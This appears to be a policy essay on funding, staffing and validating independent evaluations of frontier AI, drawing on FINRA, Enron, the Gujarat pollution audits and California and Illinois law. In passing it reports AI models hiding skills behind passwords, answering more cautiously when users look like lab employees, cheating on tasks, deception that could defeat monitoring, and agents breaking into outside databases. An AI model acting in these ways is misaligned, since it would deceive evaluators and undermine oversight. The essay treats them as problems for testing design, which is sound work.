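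Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about as much from consulting for the company as from checking its accounts. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client. According to the paper, research on financial auditing finds that such incentives systematically bias auditors towards what management wants to hear.

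A similar conflict could arise at Anthropic, which announced in September that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would get employee-like access. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. According to KPBS, the press releases about the evaluation didn't address this. There is no evidence that the relationship has affected the evaluators' work, but most financial regulators would want the two jobs kept apart.

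### FINRA's record

Under Hassabis's proposal, the laboratories would fund the testing body, as stockbrokers fund FINRA. Critics have long accused FINRA of being too lenient with the firms that pay for it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, who said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to follow the rules. Whistleblowers have also accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at major firms.

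FINRA later gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", partly as a warning to investors, but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes, counted at least 13 that deserved the label, based on customer complaints, regulatory actions and ties to brokers from expelled firms.

FINRA's defence is that the rule is meant to change how firms behave before they get the label. FINRA first identifies firms with far worse records than others of their size, then checks whether the numbers are misleading. A firm identified for the first time gets one chance to fall below the threshold by cutting staff, and can then argue its case. FINRA expected firms to improve to avoid the label and having to set money aside in a restricted account. If they did, a year without labels could mean the rule was working. SLCG also used only public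 records, while FINRA can see a firm's confidential files.

In 2021, FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood and ordered it to compensate customers, for a total of about $70 million. FINRA's rules also require its board to have more members from outside the industry than from inside it.

This defence is reasonable but hard to check, because outsiders can't see which of the 13 firms improved and which persuaded FINRA to leave them alone. An AI testing body could avoid this doubt by publishing how many developers its rules had identified, how many it had penalised and why it had spared the rest. It could withhold the names of those it spared, though the industry has so few developers that people would probably guess who they were.

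### Fees, levies, public money and assigned evaluators

Direct fees are the simplest method. The developer hires and pays an evaluator, so funding grows with demand and taxpayers pay nothing. Sexton warns that verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, whose clients would pay them, could become rubber stamps if Congress designs the system badly.

Other industries protect auditors' independence by capping how much of their income can come from one client, typically at 10% or 15%. This would be difficult in AI because an evaluator would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%, even if they all paid the same, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest a higher cap, or letting evaluators earn money from other customers.

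Under a levy, developers pay into a common fund, and the fund chooses and pays the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would have been about $10 million to $50 million for a top company in 2025. The upper figure is more than three times CAISI's budget. Under their proposal, an independent nonprofit would run the fund, and each evaluator would have to move on from a company after a set period.

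Koivula and Tlaie would start with voluntary contributions through the Frontier Model Forum, so a company that disliked its evaluator's findings could presumably stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent this. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies, already gets most of its money from such a levy, based on those companies' market value. A levy on capital spending could miss developers that rent computers from cloud companies, so it would be better to count rent as well.

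Public money removes the developers' influence but exposes testers to politics, as happened at CAISI in 2026. According to Kahn, the administration appointed Collin Burns as director in April and removed him within days because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that Arvind Raman became acting director while continuing to run CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In November, AP found that CAISI still had no permanent director.

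In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the testing agency to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others told AP that being closer to the president might bring the testers more money and attention.

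Legislation could give CAISI some protection. Shortly before the April dismissal, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, urged Congress in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* to increase CAISI's funding and "guard" its mission "against political turnover". Sexton, from the centre-left, wants CAISI to receive at least $100 million a year. Money alone wouldn't stop a president from dismissing a director or suppressing a report, so the law should also include a fixed term for the director and a duty to publish reports.

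A third party can also assign evaluators to developers, whoever provides the money. The best evidence for this comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment on the system in 2013. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they:

- assigned the auditors at random instead of letting factories choose
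- paid them a fixed fee from a central pool
- sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements
- in the second year, paid auditors more for accurate readings

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution.

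The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment did by itself. Remeasuring smoke is also easier than repeating a long evaluation of an AI model. But the experiment does show that private auditors can become much more honest when the people they audit no longer choose and pay them.

Random assignment works less well when very few evaluators have the right skills. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, suggest appointing private auditors from a pool according to their expertise. They compared nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft and medical software, and found that public bodies did more of the work themselves when the information was sensitive, the risks were uncertain and mistakes could harm outsiders. In large jurisdictions, a public AI body might need hundreds of staff. The study didn't directly measure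 how well the auditing works.

Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. A good version would use a compulsory levy, part of which would pay a government team to run the most sensitive tests. An independent office would assign private evaluators to the rest. The office shouldn't belong to the developers' own standards body, because developers would then still be choosing their evaluators indirectly.

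### How much access an evaluator needs

Evaluators need access to gather good evidence, but access doesn't guarantee it, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator could spend months inside a company, correctly find that its best-known model is well protected, and never hear about a riskier one that only employees use. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor given a million documents gets nothing done, just like an auditor given none. He thinks auditors mainly need to talk to people.

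Brundage and colleagues deal with this by defining four assurance levels, or levels of confidence that an audit can support. Testers with "black-box" access can only send a model requests and read its answers. Testers with "white-box" access can also examine its internal workings, and "grey-box" access lies in between.

| Level | Usual length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
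|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with filters on or off; some documents and interviews | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; anything the company hides |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training data and logs; decision records; interviews across the company | Secret training runs; problems in areas the auditors didn't sample |
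| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any relevant person or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that also defeats the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The independence rules also become stricter. Level 1 requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest. Level 2 adds waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and limits how much an auditor can depend on one client. From level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

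Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered level 1 achievable in January 2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible in 2027 with enough investment. SecureBio's four business days with Astra fell short of even level 1. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo lasts four months, which is long enough for level 2, but it covers too few questions about the company to count as a full level 2 audit.

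By one very uncertain estimate, a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. At the recent rate, about 70 models a year beat the Frontier Model Forum's moving threshold, so auditing each at level 1 would cost $21 million to $42 million a year, more than CAISI's entire budget. This is small compared with what developers spend, but it is a good reason to reserve the deeper audits for the few most capable models and the companies that make them.

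### Who counts as independent

The White House wants the industry to police itself, which makes the choice of evaluators more important. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some officials and AI executives think the existing groups are too close to the leading companies. METR has attracted particular criticism. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Critics also object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good. Many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most serious risks.

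METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier laboratories and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some laboratory employees. It recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

The two criticisms suggest opposite biases. Friends at a laboratory might make an evaluator too lenient, while a strong belief in AI catastrophe might make it too alarmed. These biases may not cancel out. Disclosure and rules on who may take part can reduce the bias from friendships. Bias from beliefs is harder to regulate, because anyone who has thought much about AI risk will have a view on it, including people who think the risk is small. Publishing the methods in advance and having evaluators with different views repeat the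 important tests would help more with that problem.

A rule that excluded everyone with ties to a laboratory would leave very few testers. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety specialist who has worked on AI evaluations for the government, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably had some contact with the companies. The administration applied a similar rule to Burns, and CAISI had two more directors within three months. Brundage and colleagues suggest a more practical rule. The lead auditor could not own shares in the company being audited, but a recent employee could still do a narrow technical job under someone else's direction. Everyone involved would disclose their shares.

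Chiodo also expects evaluators who work in a developer's offices to make friends at its Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Models may also respond differently to insiders. Researchers at Transluce, one of the groups working with OpenAI, found that frontier models gave slightly more cautious answers when the user appeared to be a laboratory employee. Evaluators who use employee accounts should therefore repeat some tests as ordinary customers.

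People have suggested other examiners. The contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients, and Elon Musk has proposed that American and Chinese laboratories review one another's models. A rival would look hard for faults, but it would also have a reason to exaggerate them and to copy what it learned. Academics have fewer commercial ties, and Brundage and colleagues propose training more of them as auditors. Many would have to wait, however, before taking jobs at the companies they had examined.

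## Deciding when voluntary testing should become compulsory

Well-funded, independent testers can still use a protocol that doesn't work. Hassabis would keep testing voluntary until the protocol had proved "effective and robust", and would then keep any model that failed out of the American market. He doesn't define that standard or say who would decide whether the protocol had met it. Without a definition, developers who dislike the tests can always claim that the protocol needs more proof, and officials who want more power can claim that it is ready.

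### What "effective and robust" could mean

Five checks would give the phrase some content, and each produces a figure that the testing body could publish.

One consideration is whether two teams reach the same result when they separately examine the same version of a model. Raw agreement can be misleading because most models will probably pass. If each team cleared 90% of models at random, they would still agree on 82% of them, so 90% agreement is only modestly better than chance. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how it counted cheating, which suggests that two teams with different rules could disagree badly. Under ARI's plan, each developer would eventually face two examiners in every area of risk, and a marked difference between their results would prompt a review.

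Two teams can also agree because both missed the same thing. Testers therefore need some models whose abilities someone else already knows. Teun van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide a skill behind a password, and researchers can mix models like these in with ordinary ones. If the testers find the skill in 16 of 20 such models, the protocol detects that kind of hidden ability about 80% of the time, though it may do worse on abilities that nobody planted.

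False alarms matter much more once a failed test can block a release. Suppose 70 models a year need testing and ten are dangerous. A protocol that catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones will flag nine dangerous models and six harmless ones. If only two of the 70 are dangerous, it will flag about two dangerous models and seven harmless ones. The same protocol could be good enough to decide which models need a closer look but not to block their release.

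Testers can measure how late they detect a new ability by keeping copies of old models and retesting them. If they first detect an ability in September and then find it in a model they cleared in March, they detected it at least six months late.

The last check is whether the findings match what happens after release. OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use suggested that a test can rank models correctly and still give the wrong rate of bad behaviour for each. This check is easier while testing is voluntary, because once failing models can't be released, nobody can observe whether they would have done harm. The testing body should therefore start collecting this evidence before its decisions become binding. A year without incidents would still prove little about catastrophes, which are expected to be rare.

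### How tests fall behind

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, use a mathematical model to show how missed abilities and delays arise. It works as follows:

1. Every AI system has a true level of danger on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples. Nobody can observe it directly.
2. Each test looks for one level of danger. A test for a level above the system's true one never finds anything, so there are no false alarms.
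3. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects danger. It is a lower bound, because the system may be more dangerous than the estimate but can't be less.
4. A detection rate, r, describes how well the tests cover each part of the scale.

The estimate stays at or below some level y only if every test between y and the true level, T, misses. With a constant detection rate, the probability of that is

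P = exp(−r × (T − y))

If the rate varies, testers multiply each rate by the width of the interval it covers, add the products, and then take the exponential.

Suppose officials want to know when a system passes level 5, and the tests have a rate of 0.5 per level. A system at level 10 escapes detection with probability exp(−0.5 × 5), or 8%. If the testers can't afford to develop harder tests, so that the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the probability rises to exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or 41%. These rates reproduce Bova and colleagues' results for the weaker of their two sets of tests. The table extends the example to less dangerous systems.

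| True level | Chance of missing that it passed 5, if harder tests keep up | Same chance, if they lapse | Average underestimate, if they keep up | Average underestimate, if they lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61% | 61% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 37% | 55% | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 22% | 50% | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 8% | 41% | 2.0 | 4.6 |

While the harder tests keep up, the underestimate stays near two levels, and officials could allow for it if they knew about it. Once those tests lapse, the underestimate grows with every advance. The average estimate for a system at level 10 is then only about 5.4, so the system appears to have barely passed the threshold.

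A testing body that publishes its average delay should also publish its detection rate, because the average counts only the crossings that testers eventually detect. If danger rises by one level per period, testers with a steady rate of 0.5 notice the crossing about 1.5 periods late on average. After the harder tests lapse, the average delay falls to 1.27 periods, even though testers miss far more crossings altogether.

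Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the testing budget between tests for the dangerous threshold and tests just beyond the current best systems. Testers who look only for the threshold can't see systems approaching it, so a crossing takes everyone by surprise. If they test only just beyond the current best systems, a mistake about today's level leads them to aim the next tests too low, and the errors accumulate. Bova and colleagues also find that a late start costs more, because testers have less time to build the tests and know less about how fast danger is rising.

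One of their simulations poses a particular problem for Hassabis's plan. In it, developers fund testing generously at first, then cut back as competition grows. The bias shrinks for a while, then rises abruptly just after systems pass the danger threshold. A protocol with this history could look most reliable shortly before it failed. If officials made it compulsory because of its early record, they would be relying on it at the worst time, so they would need to repeat the checks for as long as the rule lasted.

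Bova and colleagues say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. For instance, a single scale can't represent a system that is dangerous at hacking but harmless in biology. They also say that published evaluations don't reveal the real detection rates, but a testing body could estimate at least some of these rates by planting abilities in models.

### Stating the assumptions

An official who clears a model because it failed a dangerous task relies on several assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers should have to publish them and defend each one before outside experts. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI. For a model that already exists, they list three:

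- The evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the substitute task in the test can't do the real, dangerous one.
- The evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

Suppose testers clear a model, concluding that it can't break into a company because it can't find new flaws in software. This assumes that an attacker needs a new flaw. If the model can get in by tricking an employee into giving up a password, the conclusion is wrong even though the test result is correct. Someone who saw only the score couldn't notice the error, but if the testers had stated their assumption, a security specialist reading it would probably spot the error at once.

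Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, since experts can work out what human attackers would try. They see no clear way to do so for AI systems acting on their own, which might find methods that no human would consider. Predictions about future models need further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear long enough before a dangerous ability for testers to catch it in time. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can robustly justify that assumption at present.

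They would halt the development of high-risk systems whose assumptions fail the review. They also believe that many of the assumptions can't be justified today, so applying their rule strictly could stop much of frontier development. But regulators could require the list without imposing the halt. The list would be a small burden on developers, and it would show which assumptions the five checks had tested. Planted abilities test whether elicitation is good enough, and results after release test whether the substitute tasks were well chosen, but none of the checks would reveal a danger that nobody had thought to look for.

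### Whether to wait

Sexton, who wants vetting made compulsory now, argues that a voluntary scheme can't last because developers can leave whenever they like. He says such a scheme doesn't keep the government out of release decisions either, because the White House already has an effective veto, as the order against Anthropic's Fable 5 showed. By making vetting compulsory, Congress would replace an improvised power with one that has rules. He accepts that clearing a model is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", so he would make decisions to block or release a model temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.

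Sexton compares AI to cars, medicines and nuclear power, which American regulators check before the public is exposed to them. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) explains why the comparison is difficult. Drug regulators look at predefined effects on health, and nuclear regulators can focus on damage to the reactor core. AI risks are broader and vaguer, and some come from systems that don't exist yet. A mature understanding of them could take decades to develop.

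Karnofsky concludes that companies should adopt rough safety commitments early, find their flaws and revise them often, as they do with their products. He sees little sense in either a detailed law or a long wait. He thinks critics should pay less attention to how rigorous the first version is and more to how often a company revises it. He is writing mainly about voluntary commitments, and he warns that premature regulation could be ill-conceived. His argument therefore supports trying out tests early, but it doesn't by itself support requiring developers to pass them. It also depends on companies improving their commitments when they revise them, and a company under commercial pressure may weaken them instead.

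Opponents of early regulation reasonably fear that the law would lock in immature methods. If Congress had made SWE-bench Verified compulsory when it came out in August 2024, developers would have had to run a test with about 80 faulty tasks, and officials might have needed a new law to replace it. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* favors disclosure because it gives the state information while leaving companies room to experiment. The Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants a clear path from voluntary to mandatory testing. If that path were published, developers would at least know what evidence would end the voluntary phase.

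Much of this disagreement arises because "compulsory" can mean either that a developer must take the test or that it must pass. Developers can be required to take the test before the protocol is proven, because a false alarm leads to more testing rather than a ban. This requirement also produces better evidence about the protocol. If testing is voluntary, careless developers may stay away, and there will be little evidence of how well the protocol works on their models.

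It therefore seems best to make taking the tests compulsory early and passing them compulsory later, with the pass requirement introduced one danger at a time. Hacking tests might be the first that developers must pass, since testers can see whether a model got into a simulated network. Tests for deception would probably take longer because models may recognise them. The FRONTIER Act already separates the two duties to some extent. Sexton criticises the Act because it would not require anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it.

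Illinois is also introducing duties in stages. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires disclosure statements and prohibits false claims about catastrophic risk from January 2027. Safety frameworks, incident reports and yearly independent audits become compulsory in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The delay gives developers and auditors time to prepare, but the second stage takes effect on schedule whether or not anyone has shown that the audits work.

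### California's first year

California has tried disclosure first. Its law SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to explain how they deal with catastrophic risk but not to pass a test. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish a report before releasing a new model. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. A violation can cost up to $1 million. But the law sets no particular standard for these disclosures, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

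*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (November 2026), describes SB 53 mainly as a way of gathering evidence. Governments that act too early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed. The law deals with this by letting companies design their own precautions, making them disclose the evidence and giving the state some means of checking it.

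A year after California's AI transparency law passed, Singer, Bateman and colleagues call it a critical first step but want three improvements: more state capacity to evaluate models, fuller reports of serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI could fully automate AI research. They also say that risks once called hypothetical are now documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases. That weakens the 2025 objection from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that the law made developers prepare for "hypothetical risks" (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, 2025).

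The first year produced little evidence to settle whether disclosure works. The state won't start publishing annual incident summaries until 2027. These will be anonymous and combined, and may omit many important events. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the law sets a high bar for reportable incidents, such as deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Break-ins by AI agents that hurt nobody could easily fall below that bar, although a law for gathering evidence ought to collect such early warnings.

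Those break-ins did change the state's policy. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials for proposals that included some measures from SB 1047, the stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The recommendations came out on 18 November. They would have the state set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days.

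None of this is binding until the legislature acts. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

California is therefore moving towards compulsory testing because of accidents, not because anyone has shown that the tests are effective and robust. Other governments may well do the same. Legislators who act after an accident are unlikely to wait for the five checks, which is a strong reason to run them now.

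Under the California proposals, the state would set the standards and licensed verifiers would turn them into testing procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The law itself would therefore not prescribe particular tests.

### Keeping a compulsory regime revisable

Legislators can also put an expiry date on the whole regime. ARI's plan would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Reviews of each part would be staggered over the later years, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would examine every part before the end. With an expiry date, supporters have to show that the rules still work. But nine years is far too long to be the main protection against outdated tests. If the length of task that models can handle keeps doubling every four months, it will double 27 times before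 the law expires.

Expiry can also remove a useful law by accident. A 2015 American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress hadn't renewed it, though Congress revived it about six weeks later. A testing regime could lapse in the same way during a budget dispute, possibly just before a dangerous release. It would be safer to let only the power to block releases expire and to keep the duties to take tests and report incidents.

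Scheduled reviews are better suited to coverage rules and pass marks, provided the reviewer has the power to change them. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's definitions, but the legislature has to adopt them. FPF's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general make such changes directly. The final version gives elected legislators more control but makes updates slower.

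ARI would let the regulator update the standards on a fixed cycle. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if safety science improved, but it could never accept a lower margin of safety. It could add areas of risk but not remove any of the original ones. This prevents companies from lobbying the standards down, but a strict rule based on a mistake could be hard to undo before the nine years are up. ARI would also let a developer's stronger precautions lead to higher requirements in the next cycle, which brings back the ratchet effect and gives developers a reason to hide improvements.

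Automatic triggers can prompt action between scheduled reviews. Under the California recommendations, every emergency shutdown order would lead to an investigation and updated safety guidance. In ARI's plan, an incident report or a whistleblower could set off an examination, and developers would have four business days to report a major change in how far they had automated their own research. Triggers work only for events somebody foresaw, so scheduled reviews are still needed.

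The five checks could also serve as triggers. If testers began to miss too many planted abilities, even a model that passed would have its release limited until the testers had improved the tests. If false alarms became too common, officials would need a second team to confirm a fail before they could block a release. Someone other than the testers would have to plant the abilities, because testers would be tempted to pick easy ones.
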